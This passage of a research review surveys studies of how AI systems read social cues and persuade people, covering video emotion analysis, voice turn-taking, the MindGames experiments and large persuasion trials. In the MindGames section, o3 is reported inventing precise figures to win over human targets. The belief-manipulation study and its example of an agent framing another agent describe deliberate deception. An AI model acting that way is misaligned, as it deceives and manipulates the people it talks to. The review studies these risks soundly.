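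The study did not test chatbots that can take in video and answer questions about it, the systems most people would now think of first. Of the models it tested, 348 processed still images and only eight processed video. The language models included older ones such as GPT-2 and BERT. The study is good evidence about what vision models learned from labelled pictures and clips, but weak evidence about 2026 chatbots that take in video.

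Part of the gap may be easy to close. Qin and Isik (2025), in *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding*, used existing software to work out where each person in the same clips was standing and which way they were facing, using just 12 numbers per clip. Adding these numbers to the vision models raised the average correlation with viewers' ratings by 0.29 for whether people were facing each other and by 0.15 for whether they were communicating. Position and direction were much less useful without depth information. So the models were missing basic spatial information about the scene. Inferring people's motives would probably take more than this.

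Chatbots that accept video do better, but mostly when the people in the video are acting. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (Licht, 2026) tested Google's Gemini Flash models and several open models on arousal, meaning how intensely a speaker expresses emotion. In one set of videos, 24 actors spoke one of two bland sentences, such as "Kids are talking by the door", with different emotions. In the other, politicians spoke in the Canadian House of Commons. Licht compared the models' scores with the average ratings of human viewers.

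| Videos | Best model | Correlation with viewers' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Actors in a studio | Qwen 3 Omni | 0.72 |
| Politicians in parliament | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.46 |

The result for the actors is close to the reliability of the human ratings. For the parliamentary speeches, the best model's scores accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in viewers' ratings of intensity. Removing background noise and masking the surroundings didn't reliably help, so poor footage is unlikely to be the whole reason for the weaker result. Tests that use posed expressions make models seem better at reading emotion than they are, as they do with people. Most of the models also underestimated men's intensity more than women's, which made women seem more emotional by comparison.

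Intensity is also the quality that a transcript conveys worst. When one group rated the parliamentary speeches from video and another from transcripts, their ratings of intensity correlated at only 0.12, compared with 0.71 for their ratings of how positive or negative the speeches were. So the models are weak at judging the quality for which video adds the most information. Even on how positive or negative a speech was, the models Licht tested did better with the text than with the video.

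These studies test how well AI systems judge how someone in a video appears. A persuader also needs to predict how a person will feel about what they see, and Gemini did this fairly well. *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (Asanuma, Koide-Majima and colleagues, 2025) tested its predictions of how strongly 550 short clips would make viewers feel each of 80 emotions. For each clip, its predictions correlated with the viewers' reports at 0.37 on average. The reports of two groups of viewers correlated with each other at only 0.31, though just two people in each group rated each emotion, which would lower that number. Gemini was good at predicting the broad kind of feeling a clip would produce, but less good at telling similar clips apart.

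Tests on real conversations are rarer. For *Social Human Robot Embodied Conversation (SHREC) Dataset*, Lee, Kim and colleagues collected about 400 videos of people talking with a small tabletop robot, many in their own homes or student rooms. Trained annotators marked where the robot made a social mistake, such as interrupting, and the researchers asked 18 models from 2024 and 2025 to do the same.

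| Task | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether the robot made a social mistake | 77% | 55% |
| Choose the reason for a known mistake (five options) | 63% | 55% |
| Choose what the robot should have done (five options) | 54% | 48% |

The best model was barely better than chance at spotting mistakes, but once a mistake had been identified, it was only 6 points behind people at choosing a better response. This is nearly the reverse of the voice results, where the leading systems often detected the cue but then made the wrong decision. Low frame rates may partly explain the trouble with spotting mistakes. Most of the models that accept images process about one frame per second, so they can miss a glance away or a brief frown. Faster sampling would take more computing power but no new understanding, so this weakness should shrink. The models in the test are also old by now.

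### Machine turn-taking

A voice system in a live conversation also has to decide when to speak. People do this by predicting how a sentence will end, but many voice systems still wait for silence. Full-duplex systems, which can listen and speak at the same time, could do better.

*TurnBench* (Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 turn-taking systems on 30 hours of conversation between pairs of voice actors. Three annotators had labelled every turn, interruption and backchannel. The researchers measured how many ends of turns each system detected, how often it mistook a pause in the middle of a turn for the end, and how long it took. The table shows some of the results for two research models and for commercial systems tested in June 2026.

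| System | Ends of turns detected | Pauses mistaken for an end | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Realtime, responding to silence | 96% | 53% | 0.28 seconds |
| OpenAI Realtime, also considering the words | 30% | 2% | 0.79 seconds |
| Gemini 3.1 Live | 66% | 2% | 1.23 seconds |
| Moshi, an open full-duplex model | 23% | 4% | 0.70 seconds |
| VAP, a specialised turn predictor | 85% | 6% | 0.37 seconds |

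Excluding interruptions, the actors typically began speaking about 0.15 seconds before the other person had finished. They overlapped more than people do on ordinary phone calls, but no system came close to their timing without constantly interrupting. Gemini's delay includes the time it took to produce a reply and send it over the network, so it doesn't only reflect a failure to notice that the speaker had finished.

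VAP, which predicts who will be speaking over the next few moments, did well after the researchers trained it on similar conversations. This suggests that the problem is solvable. The researchers have released 104 hours of labelled recordings that other developers can use to train their own models.

Backchannels are harder, because the first instant of an "mm hm" sounds just like the start of an interruption. OpenAI's silence-based setting reacted to real interruptions within about 0.2 seconds, but it also treated 46% of backchannels and stray noises as interruptions. VAP waited about a second and was wrong about 11% of the time. That delay may be acceptable, since the actors themselves kept talking for about 1.5 seconds after someone interrupted them. Even after recognising that an "mm" isn't an interruption, a system would still have to work out what it means, as the mediator did in judging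 that it wasn't quite a "yes".

Developers often report results on Full-Duplex-Bench, which tests whether a system waits through a user's pauses, gives backchannels, answers promptly and stops when interrupted. According to *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026), a newer version adds situations such as a third person talking to the user. Some recent systems score almost perfectly on part of the test. In *D2* (2026), a full-duplex version of Qwen3-Omni took its turn 99% of the time when the user had finished, with a delay of about half a second. But it stayed silent through only 21% of the short pauses in the middle of the user's sentences. BayLing-Duplex, another system in the comparison, waited through 72% of the pauses but took more than five seconds to answer. The models in *TASTE2* (2026) needed over a second for a smooth change of turn.

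A system can therefore score highly for prompt answers even if it often speaks too soon. Stokoe's caller was silent for 0.7 seconds before admitting that she didn't want to see her neighbour. A system that spoke during that silence might never have heard the objection.

Better timing wouldn't enable a system to recognize when it needs to speak. For *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed*, Peng, Nuchged and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 monologues and varied one sentence in each. Depending on the version, the speaker made a false claim, was about to do something dangerous, asked the model a question or fell silent. They tested five families of full-duplex models, none from OpenAI or Google.

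PersonaPlex, one of the more responsive models, started talking within four seconds in 10% of trials after a neutral sentence, 34% after a direct question and 83% after a silence of 1.5 seconds. It did so in 7% of trials after a false claim and 16% after a dangerous plan. Inviting the models to interrupt if they heard something wrong or unsafe made almost no difference.

The researchers then gave PersonaPlex and Moshi ten seconds of silence to respond. PersonaPlex nearly always replied, but only 15% of its replies to a false claim questioned it, and only 7% of its replies to a dangerous plan contained a warning. Moshi did no better. The models mostly kept chatting about the topic, and sometimes went along with the claim.

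Peng and colleagues leave open whether the models failed to detect the problem or detected it without responding. They measured how likely both models were to produce a word at each moment, to check for a suppressed tendency to speak. A direct question raised that likelihood, while a false claim slightly lowered it. Whatever the cause, a persuader built on one of these models would tend to speak when the target stopped talking, whether or not the target had just said something that needed an answer.

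## Experiments in which the persuader must find out what the target thinks

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* and an earlier paper by the same group, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, use a game called MindGames to test whether language models ask the target questions and whether they can use the answers. When the target was a strictly rational computer program, human persuaders did far better than o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025, but o3 did at least as well as human persuaders when the targets were people.

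### How the game works

Each game offers three proposals on a policy question, such as school lunches or settling the Moon. A proposal can raise, lower or not affect each of three attributes. The persuader and the target like and dislike different attributes, and the persuader has to get the target to choose the persuader's favourite proposal. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five.

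The table shows a game about AI policy, adapted from the paper's example with some effects invented. The target likes all three attributes equally. The persuader cares only about safety, so wants proposal A.

| Effect on | Proposal A | Proposal B | Proposal C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Raises | None | Lowers (unknown to target) |
| Development speed | Raises (unknown to target) | Raises (unknown to target) | Raises |
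| Public trust | Lowers | Raises (unknown to target) | None |

The target gives a proposal one point for each attribute it raises and subtracts one for each it lowers, counting only the effects the target knows about.

| What the persuader has revealed | A | B | C | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A raises speed | 1 | 0 | 1 | C (in a tie, the program keeps its earlier choice) |
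| A raises speed, C lowers safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| All four missing facts | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The persuader wins by revealing two of the facts and keeping quiet about B. The researchers designed every game this way so that a persuader can't win by telling the target everything or by praising only one proposal.

In the revealed version of the game, the persuader can see what the target knows and likes, and can win with a single message. In the hidden version, the persuader has to find this out, because it determines which facts to reveal. If the target in the example disliked development speed, hearing that A raises it would make A look worse.

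### A target that volunteers nothing

In the first experiment, the target was a program that always chose the best proposal based on the information it had. It answered questions truthfully and accepted any fact it was given, but it never volunteered information and ignored rhetoric. GPT-4o classified each of the persuader's messages as asking for information, revealing it, both or neither, and the program replied with set phrases. o3 played about 200 games of each version. The human results came from the first paper, in which 124 people played 401 games.

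Guessing rarely works in this game. The researchers' estimate of chance assumes that two of the nine facts are necessary and two others spoil the result. A persuader who picks facts at random, possibly repeating some, does best with six picks:

(7/9)⁶ × [1 − 2(6/7)⁶ + (5/7)⁶] ≈ 0.22 × 0.34 ≈ 7.5%.

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts. The second is the chance that the picks then include both necessary facts.

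o3 won 6% of the hidden games, no better than chance, while people won 29%. In the revealed games o3 won 65% and people only 22%. So o3 was good at choosing facts once it knew the target's mind, but bad at finding out what was in it. People seem to have had the opposite problem, since seeing the target's mind didn't help them. A player has to keep track of up to 17 pieces of information, and the researchers suspect that many people never fully understood the instructions. Some lost every game, while others won all of theirs.

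o3 did ask questions in the hidden games, an average of 4.7 per game compared with 6.1 for people. But it also revealed 5.3 facts, about twice as many as people did. In one published game, it began by praising proposal A for speeding up AI development and raising public trust. It didn't ask how the target felt about speed and trust until its fourth message, and the target disliked both. o3 then argued that faster progress would be a good thing after all. Finally it made up sizes for the effects, so that A came out ahead in its own arithmetic. The program didn't budge. A human player who won a hidden game began by asking what the target was choosing and what it liked, and only then started revealing facts.

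The first paper found a similar pattern in o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model revealed an average of 2.3 facts in its first message, compared with 0.5 for people. None of the people had won after one message, but 20% had after three and 29% after eight. The models did about as well with one message as with eight.

### Unable to ask, or just not asking

A model might reveal facts too early because it doesn't understand that the target has a mind of its own, or because it doesn't understand that this game calls for questions. In the first paper, researchers tried to separate these possibilities by changing the instructions for the hidden version. A hint that it might help to ask about the target's preferences didn't improve results. But o1-preview's success rate rose from about 20% to 60% when the researchers showed it an example of a successful game, and to 80% when they made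 it choose explicitly, on each turn, between asking and revealing.

The researchers ran only 20 games of each variant, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. Still, 80% is close to the 78% that o1-preview achieved when it was shown from the start what the target thought. The model could evidently understand and use the target's answers, but had mostly failed to ask for them.

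Three weaker models, GPT-4o and two of Meta's Llama models, also asked more questions in these variants but didn't win more often. Asking questions and using the answers are therefore partly separate skills.

The researchers regard knowing what to ask as an essential part of theory of mind, because it shows that the persuader has some idea of what the other person thinks and can see what is missing from it. That is reasonable, but the newer paper acknowledges other explanations for o3's failure. o3 may be weak at planning several steps ahead in general, or may lose track of who knows what. It may also have expected a normal conversation, in which a partner with an objection would say so.

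GPT-4o's classification errors are a less likely explanation. A researcher checked 74 messages from the three experiments and found that GPT-4o had missed 8 of the 34 that revealed something, so the program probably ignored some facts it should have taken into account. But GPT-4o also classified the messages in the revealed games, where o3 won ten times as often.

The hidden games also don't test how well a persuader notices cues. The program never hesitates or sounds doubtful, and it answers direct questions honestly. The mediator in Stokoe's recording had to rely on an "mm" and a silence. A model that learned to ask the right questions in MindGames might still miss cues like these.

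### When the targets were people

The second experiment replaced the program with people, who typed their replies freely. The researchers assigned them likes and dislikes and offered them a dollar for each game in which they chose the proposal that best matched those preferences. The third experiment used people's own preferences. Targets first said whether they wanted each attribute to increase or decrease, and persuaders could now also win by changing what the target cared about. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal.

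| Target | Target's mind | o3 | Human persuaders | Games kept (o3, people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Hidden | 6% | 29% | About 200 each |
| Program | Revealed | 65% | 22% | About 200 each |
| People with assigned preferences | Hidden | 51% | 34% | 43, 44 |
| People with assigned preferences | Revealed | 66% | 35% | 35, 62 |
| People with their own preferences | Hidden | 43% | 37% | 23, 57 |
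| People with their own preferences | Revealed | 94% | 54% | 18, 48 |

o3's leads over human persuaders in the hidden games with human targets were small enough to be chance. Its leads in the revealed games were statistically significant, though the one in the third experiment falls just short if you correct for the number of hypotheses the researchers tested.

In these experiments, the researchers kept a game only if the target's first choice, made before any messages, was the one the program would have made. This left 184 of 413 games in the second experiment and 146 of 422 in the third. In the third experiment, they dropped about three-quarters of o3's completed games and about half of those with human persuaders. Some of the excluded targets may have been careless, but others may have had preferences that a few survey answers didn't capture.

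The remaining groups are small. The 94% is 17 games out of 18, and o3's 43% in the hidden version is 10 out of 23, which is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 63%. When the researchers put the excluded games back in, o3's lead in the revealed version remained, and its lead in the hidden version of the third experiment also became significant. But some of the added targets may have preferred the persuader's proposal from the start, so some wins in those games may not have required persuasion.

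We can be fairly confident that o3 did much better with people than with the program, and at least as well as the human persuaders. The exact size of its lead is much less certain.

### Why people were easier to persuade

o3 didn't start asking more questions when it faced people. It nearly stopped asking them. The table shows averages per game for the hidden version.

| Target | o3: questions | o3: facts revealed | People: questions | People: facts revealed |
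|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 4.7 | 5.3 | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| People with assigned preferences | 0.4 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| People with their own preferences | 0.6 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |

In the second experiment, o3 asked more questions when it was shown what the target thought (2.2 per game) than when it wasn't (0.4). A persuader using questions to fill gaps in its knowledge would do the reverse.

Questions became less important partly because human targets volunteered information. A target who asks which option is best for the environment shows a preference by asking. In a game about ocean energy, one target told o3 that the health of the oceans mattered most, and o3 immediately presented its proposal as the best one for the oceans. This was a revealed game, so o3 had already seen the target's survey answers, but a persuader without them would have learned of this priority from the remark.

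Volunteered information can't be the whole explanation, though. The researchers worked out what the program would have chosen given the facts revealed in each conversation. In the hidden games of the second experiment, o3 persuaded 51% of its human targets, but the same facts would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time. For human persuaders, the figures were 34% and 2%. So almost none of o3's or the human persuaders' successes came from finding the two winning facts.

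This comparison may understate the persuaders' ability. A persuader has no reason to reveal a second fact to someone who agrees after hearing one good one. Several of the published targets agreed almost at once, but persuaders talking to the program had to keep going.

Human targets also accommodated the persuader. When two proposals are tied, the program always sticks with its earlier choice, but a person may see no harm in choosing the one the other player wants. In the second experiment, targets made the same choice as the program would have in 61% of games. In another 20%, they made a different choice that looked just as good given what they knew. In the remaining 19%, they made a better choice for themselves than the program would have.

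What a target can infer from being lobbied may explain that last group. The other player knows more and is pushing hard for A, so the target might conclude that there is something good about A. In some games the persuader's proposal was in fact better for both players than the target's first choice. The instructions also told targets to listen to the other player. Following a better-informed partner is often sensible, but the same trust helps liars, and it means the persuader doesn't have to know what the target thinks.

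o3 took advantage of that trust in some of the published conversations. All the persuaders knew was whether each proposal raised or lowered each attribute, but o3 gave the target in one ocean-energy game precise figures for collisions with wildlife and said that 2% of revenue would pay for restoring kelp and coral. In a game about school lunches, it claimed that too much choice leads children to throw away up to a fifth of their trays. The target replied "True. I'm beginning to change my mind" and eventually chose o3's proposal.

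Because o3 invented these details, the experiments show deception as well as persuasion. The target had no easy way to check the details. The researchers didn't report how often o3 invented details, so we can't tell how many of its wins depended on them.

The paper suggests that o3 may have succeeded by flooding its targets with information, but its statistics give this little support. Once the researchers controlled for who the persuader was, revealing more facts wasn't reliably linked to success, and in the second experiment longer messages were linked to less success. The samples are too small to rule the idea out, and the count of facts about the proposals leaves out invented details like the kelp.

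### Does persuasion need planning theory of mind?

The paper concludes that a persuader can succeed without planning theory of mind, because o3 persuaded people despite showing no sign of this ability when the game required it. This is convincing for ordinary persuasion of fairly willing people. Even the human persuaders, who had shown in the first experiment that they could question a target and use the answers, mostly didn't do so when the target was a person.

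But "without planning theory of mind" is too strong a description of what o3 did. In the revealed games with the program, it worked out about two-thirds of the time which facts would change a particular target's choice, which is a large part of planning theory of mind. It also responded to objections. When the target in the school-lunch game praised proposal A for offering more choice, o3 argued that more choice would mean more waste and less healthy eating. A persuader can respond to an objection like this without asking any questions, and the program's score wouldn't count it as a success.

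In the third experiment, knowing the target's preferences also seemed to help. o3 persuaded 43% of people when it couldn't see their preferences and 94% when it could. If that difference is real, o3 missed about half of its potential wins by not finding out what people wanted. The evidence is shaky, because the difference is no longer statistically significant when the excluded games are counted. The increase from 51% to 66% in the second experiment could also be due to chance. Still, these results fit the idea that a persuader can do fairly well without understanding the target, but much better with that understanding.

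None of the targets in these experiments was like a person resisting manipulation. The program was stubborn but answered every question honestly. The people were mostly cooperative and had little to lose from a decision about a hypothetical ocean-energy scheme. Someone protecting their savings might refuse to say what worries them and distrust the persuader. The experiments therefore count strongly against the claim that all effective persuasion needs planning theory of mind, but they don't test the narrower claim that getting people to act against their own interests needs it.

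### Creating beliefs through action

A manipulator can also change what someone believes without talking to them, by controlling what they see. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, from June 2026, tests this in a simulated building with rooms, objects and characters. The player receives goals for what should be true in the building and what the characters should believe, and tries to achieve them by moving characters and objects.

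For example, Olivia should believe that the laptop is in the break room when it is really in reception. The player can do this in three moves:

1. Take Olivia and the laptop to the break room, so that she sees it there.
2. Send Olivia to the cafeteria.
3. Move the laptop to reception while she is away.

Harder goals involve beliefs about beliefs, such as making Liam wrongly think that Olivia knows where the laptop is. Some tasks require the player to achieve up to three goals at once.

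Six models and 40 people attempted 600 tasks, with each person taking 15. The models also answered ordinary questions about the characters' beliefs in matching stories. The table shows the share of tasks that each completed.

| Player | Creating only true beliefs | Creating false beliefs | Answering questions about false beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 80% | 77% |
| People | 89% | 55% | Not tested |
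| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 48% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 77% | 36% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 34% | 84% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88% | Under 1% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86% | 0% | 7% |

The two Haiku models, both from 2024, almost never created a false belief. To create a true belief, the player mostly needs to let the character see what happened. To create a false one, the player must also keep the character from seeing anything that would correct it, and people found this harder too. The middle three models understood the stories well but often couldn't create the beliefs, while GPT-5, released in August 2025, was about as good at creating beliefs as at understanding the stories.

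The human scores may slightly overstate how well people generally do, because the researchers admitted only participants who passed two practice tasks. The researchers also gave participants a drag-and-drop display, after a text-only version produced unexpectedly low scores in a pilot. GPT-5 still created false beliefs more often than people did, though its results varied slightly more across the five settings, which ranged from a hospital to a wedding reception.

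These tasks resemble the revealed version of MindGames because the player doesn't have to find out what the characters think. Characters go wherever the player sends them and believe exactly what they have seen. The study therefore shows that a 2025 model could plan how to produce a false belief when it knew how beliefs form. It doesn't show that the model could fool a real person, who might walk back into the room or become suspicious.

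Even so, a system that controls which documents or search results someone sees may be able to mislead them without reading their reactions. The researchers give the example of an AI agent that frames another agent for its own misconduct by making some evidence easy to find and suppressing the rest.

### Later models

Neither MindGames paper tested a model newer than o3, and evidence from other studies on whether the weakness has persisted is mixed. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on household tasks that several AI agents had to complete together. Each agent had private information and could send only a few messages, so it had to work out what its partners needed to know. The researchers checked beforehand that the agents could do the tasks when each had all the information.

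On the harder set of tasks, GPT-5.4, from 2026, correctly answered 44% of questions about what its partners knew but completed only 3% of the tasks. o3 answered 53% correctly and completed 5%. Common causes of failure included not passing on information and ignoring what a partner could not do.

This is weaker evidence than it looks that models can't use what they know about others. The researchers generated the harder tasks mostly from examples that leading models had failed, which partly explains the low completion rates. On the standard set, GPT-5.4 completed about 18% of tasks and answered about 18% of questions correctly, while a Gemini Pro model completed 39% of tasks and answered 28% of questions correctly. Working with partners also differs from persuading someone, though both involve deciding what to tell other people.

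Newer results suggest that AI systems are getting better at asking questions. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, built 120 scenarios in which a language model plays someone resisting a request about a matter such as their health or money. Each target has a hidden reason for resisting, such as a firm belief, a threat to their identity, a dislike of pressure or mixed feelings. The persuader sees only the conversation. The targets become more stubborn if the persuader pushes too hard or keeps repeating an argument.

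Liu and colleagues trained a small model, with 4 billion weights, to persuade these targets. They rewarded it for winning agreement, for good strategy and for making the target more receptive from one message to the next. They never told it to ask questions first, but after training it asked about the target's concerns in about 80% of its opening messages, then moved on to concrete plans and requests for a decision. Its rate of full agreement reached 52.5%, compared with 25.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of the models without this training. But Claude Haiku 4.5 also tended to ask first and propose later, so a model can have this habit, which o1-preview and o3 lacked, without special training.

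How far such results apply to people depends on how realistic the simulated target is. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, compared five leading 2026 models with a script that only repeated that a claim was true or false. When an ordinary language model played the target, the script was more persuasive than four of the five models. When the target kept an explicit record of its related beliefs and updated them after each message, the script was less persuasive than all five.

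That is a problem for any persuader that practises on AI systems. Liu and colleagues' targets follow stricter rules than an ordinary chatbot playing a role, but the researchers wrote those rules so that success would depend on working out why the target was resisting. The result shows that a small model can learn to ask before it argues, but not that asking would make it more persuasive with people. In MindGames, people often gave in to a persuader that had hardly asked them anything.

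## Trials of how strongly chatbots move people

The MindGames results with human targets each came from a few dozen conversations in a game about invented proposals. A far larger trial has since compared AI systems with people who persuade professionally or in competitions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, analysed 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems were more persuasive than every group of humans they faced, and lost their lead only when the researchers made them write as slowly and as briefly as a person.

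### Five groups of human persuaders

In the first three of the trial's four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The persuasive effect is the difference, in percentage points, from a control group that chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something non-political. Six models did the persuading, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all instructed to rely on information.

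The researchers recruited three groups of skilled human opponents, along with ordinary online workers as a baseline. The first group had come through a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The second was made up of 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten proposals themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The third group was 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations each while working there. The best performer in each of these three groups won £1,000.

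Later, 43 of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point.

| Persuaders | Number | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
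| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems moved people by about 13 points. Coaching probably helped the debaters less than it appears to in the table. They trailed the AI conversations in the same experiment by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points after, but the debaters' own improvement was small enough that it could be due to chance.

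The best individual persuaders didn't close the gap either. The researchers estimated a separate effect for each persuader in the first two experiments, and the highest was 9.9 points. Persuaders within each group differed very little, with a standard deviation of around 0.7 points, though that figure is rough because most of them held fewer than 30 conversations. Still, if skill at reading people were a big advantage in typed chat, one would expect a few persuaders to do much better than the others in their group.

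In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying mainly on a social approach, meaning stories, the other person's values, or open questions and careful listening. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones built on facts, and they were 6.0 points less persuasive than conversations with AI.

AI's lead was larger among people who disagreed with the proposal at the start, even though the limiting argument is most plausible for resistant targets. Of these opponents, 48% ended up in favour after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. However, the participants were paid volunteers who had nothing to lose by changing their opinion about a policy.

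*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025, in which AI systems were on average about as persuasive as people. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

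### Slowing the AI down

An unrestricted AI in the trial wrote 294 words per message and replied in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. To see how much length and speed mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues limited some of the AI persuaders to about 55 words per message and slowed their replies to about 92 seconds. The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points, plus or minus about 1.7.

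Even when slowed down, the AI was as persuasive as the best group of people in the trial and about twice as persuasive as the ordinary online workers. Speed and length explain its lead over expert humans at full speed, but not why it still matched them when slowed down.

The restriction also changed several things together. Short messages hold fewer facts and leave less room to acknowledge what the other person has just written, and a wait of a minute and a half gives people time to think of objections. Restricting the AI lowered participants' later ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points out of 100, and their sense of being understood by about 7. Information seems to have been most, but not all, of what the AI lost.

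### Counting claims

The researchers favour the explanation that people are persuaded by facts, or at least by statements that sound like facts. They used an automated system to count the checkable claims in each conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37, and the slowed-down AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. Each doubling of the number of claims went with roughly the same gain in persuasion.

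A correlation between 13 averages can't establish that the claims caused the persuasion. Persuaders who make many claims also tend to write more and know more, and the experiment randomly varied the length and speed of messages rather than the number of claims in them. When the researchers put both the number of claims and the word count into the same statistical model, claims had the stronger link to persuasion, which is some evidence that they matter more than wordiness.

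The coached debaters fit the explanation less well. Coaching added 1.6 claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies that they made only four or five. The slowed-down AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive. Perhaps the debaters picked better claims, or tailored them more closely to the other person's objections. With these conversations included, people were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI at the same number of claims, though that difference could be due to chance.

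Even if claims do cause persuasion, they might do it in several ways. Each claim could add a little, or a long list could look like a strong case. More claims could also raise the odds of including the one argument that matters to this person. Suppose each claim independently has a 5% chance of convincing the person. The chance that at least one works is 46% with 12 claims (1 − 0.95¹²) and 85% with 37. A perceptive persuader might find the right argument by asking two good questions, but a chatbot that can send 37 claims could include it without knowing which one it is.

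Experiments on conspiracy theories suggest that a few well-aimed facts can be enough. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had 2,193 American adults take part in two experiments. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, and in most conditions an AI then argued against it. The researchers changed one feature at a time:

- Telling the AI to be brief, which roughly halved its replies, didn't detectably weaken the effect.
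- Telling participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds made no clear difference, and neither did presenting the exchange as a debate.
- A single message that answered the person's stated reasons worked about as well as a conversation.
- Telling the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning weakened the effect substantially.

The researchers sized the first experiment to detect a halving of the effect, so they may have missed a smaller reduction from brevity. The single-message result matters more for reading people's reactions, because the AI changed people's minds without being able to adjust to any reaction. It did have their reasons in writing, which a persuader would normally have to draw out.

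*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study by Hackenburg's group, found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a fixed message by the same model that wasn't written for anyone in particular. Together with the previous result, this may mean that knowing what a person thinks helps a great deal, and that watching how they react to the answer helps much less. The conversations may also have been more persuasive simply because they contained more text.

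### What typed chat leaves out

Typing leaves both sides without most of the small cues described earlier. In the expert trial, the two partners took strict turns, and the human persuaders couldn't start typing until the other person's message arrived. Like the AI, they had only the words of finished messages to go on.

The trial therefore shows that strong persuasion is possible without these cues, but it didn't measure how much they would add face to face, or who would gain more from them. Canvassers presumably learned most of their skills by talking, so typed chat may have kept them from using much of what they had learned. The realtime voice systems that Bartelds and colleagues tested could often detect distress but didn't adjust their responses to it, which suggests that adding a voice channel would help human persuaders more than it would help current AI systems.

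Speech would also take away much of the AI's advantage from saying more. At 150 words a minute, an average message from the unrestricted AI would take about two minutes to say aloud, and few people would listen that long without interrupting. A spoken persuader would probably have to keep closer to the restricted pace. At that pace, AI only tied with the coached debaters, and neither side could hear the other. If reading reactions gives people an edge anywhere, spoken conversation is a likely place.

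There are also reasons to expect a small difference. In Hall and Schmid Mast's experiment, people who read only a transcript still inferred others' thoughts about two-thirds as well as people who had video and sound. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which video added little to political messages, and an experiment in which skilled listening added nothing. Researchers have begun to give chatbots cues that even a human partner would miss. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), 24 people in virtual reality spoke with a chatbot that argued against their views and could read their heart rate and pupil size. That group is too small to detect a gain of a few points, which is the size that matters in persuasion trials.

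### Donations and fading effects

A scammer or a fundraiser wants people to do something, not just to agree. The expert trial's fourth experiment gave people a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what donations achieve.

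Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised donations by an average of 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI was therefore about three times as effective, but the true ratio could be quite different because the canvassers' figure is uncertain (from 1.5 to 11.6 pence). Most of the AI's lead came from donors giving more, while the share of people who gave anything rose by 6 percentage points. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers.

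Giving away part of an unexpected pound is easy, and arguments that change opinions don't always change behaviour. The same group studied political actions such as signing petitions in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026). Conversations with AI had sizable effects on what people did, but these can be unrelated to the effects on what people think, and conversations packed with information were less effective at producing action. The claim counts may therefore be of little use for predicting how a chatbot would get someone to hand over money.

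Most of the shift in opinion also wore off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people from the first three experiments for their views again, five to ten months after the conversation, and 2,782 replied. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the group's 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month, so much of the fading seems to happen early. When donors received a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

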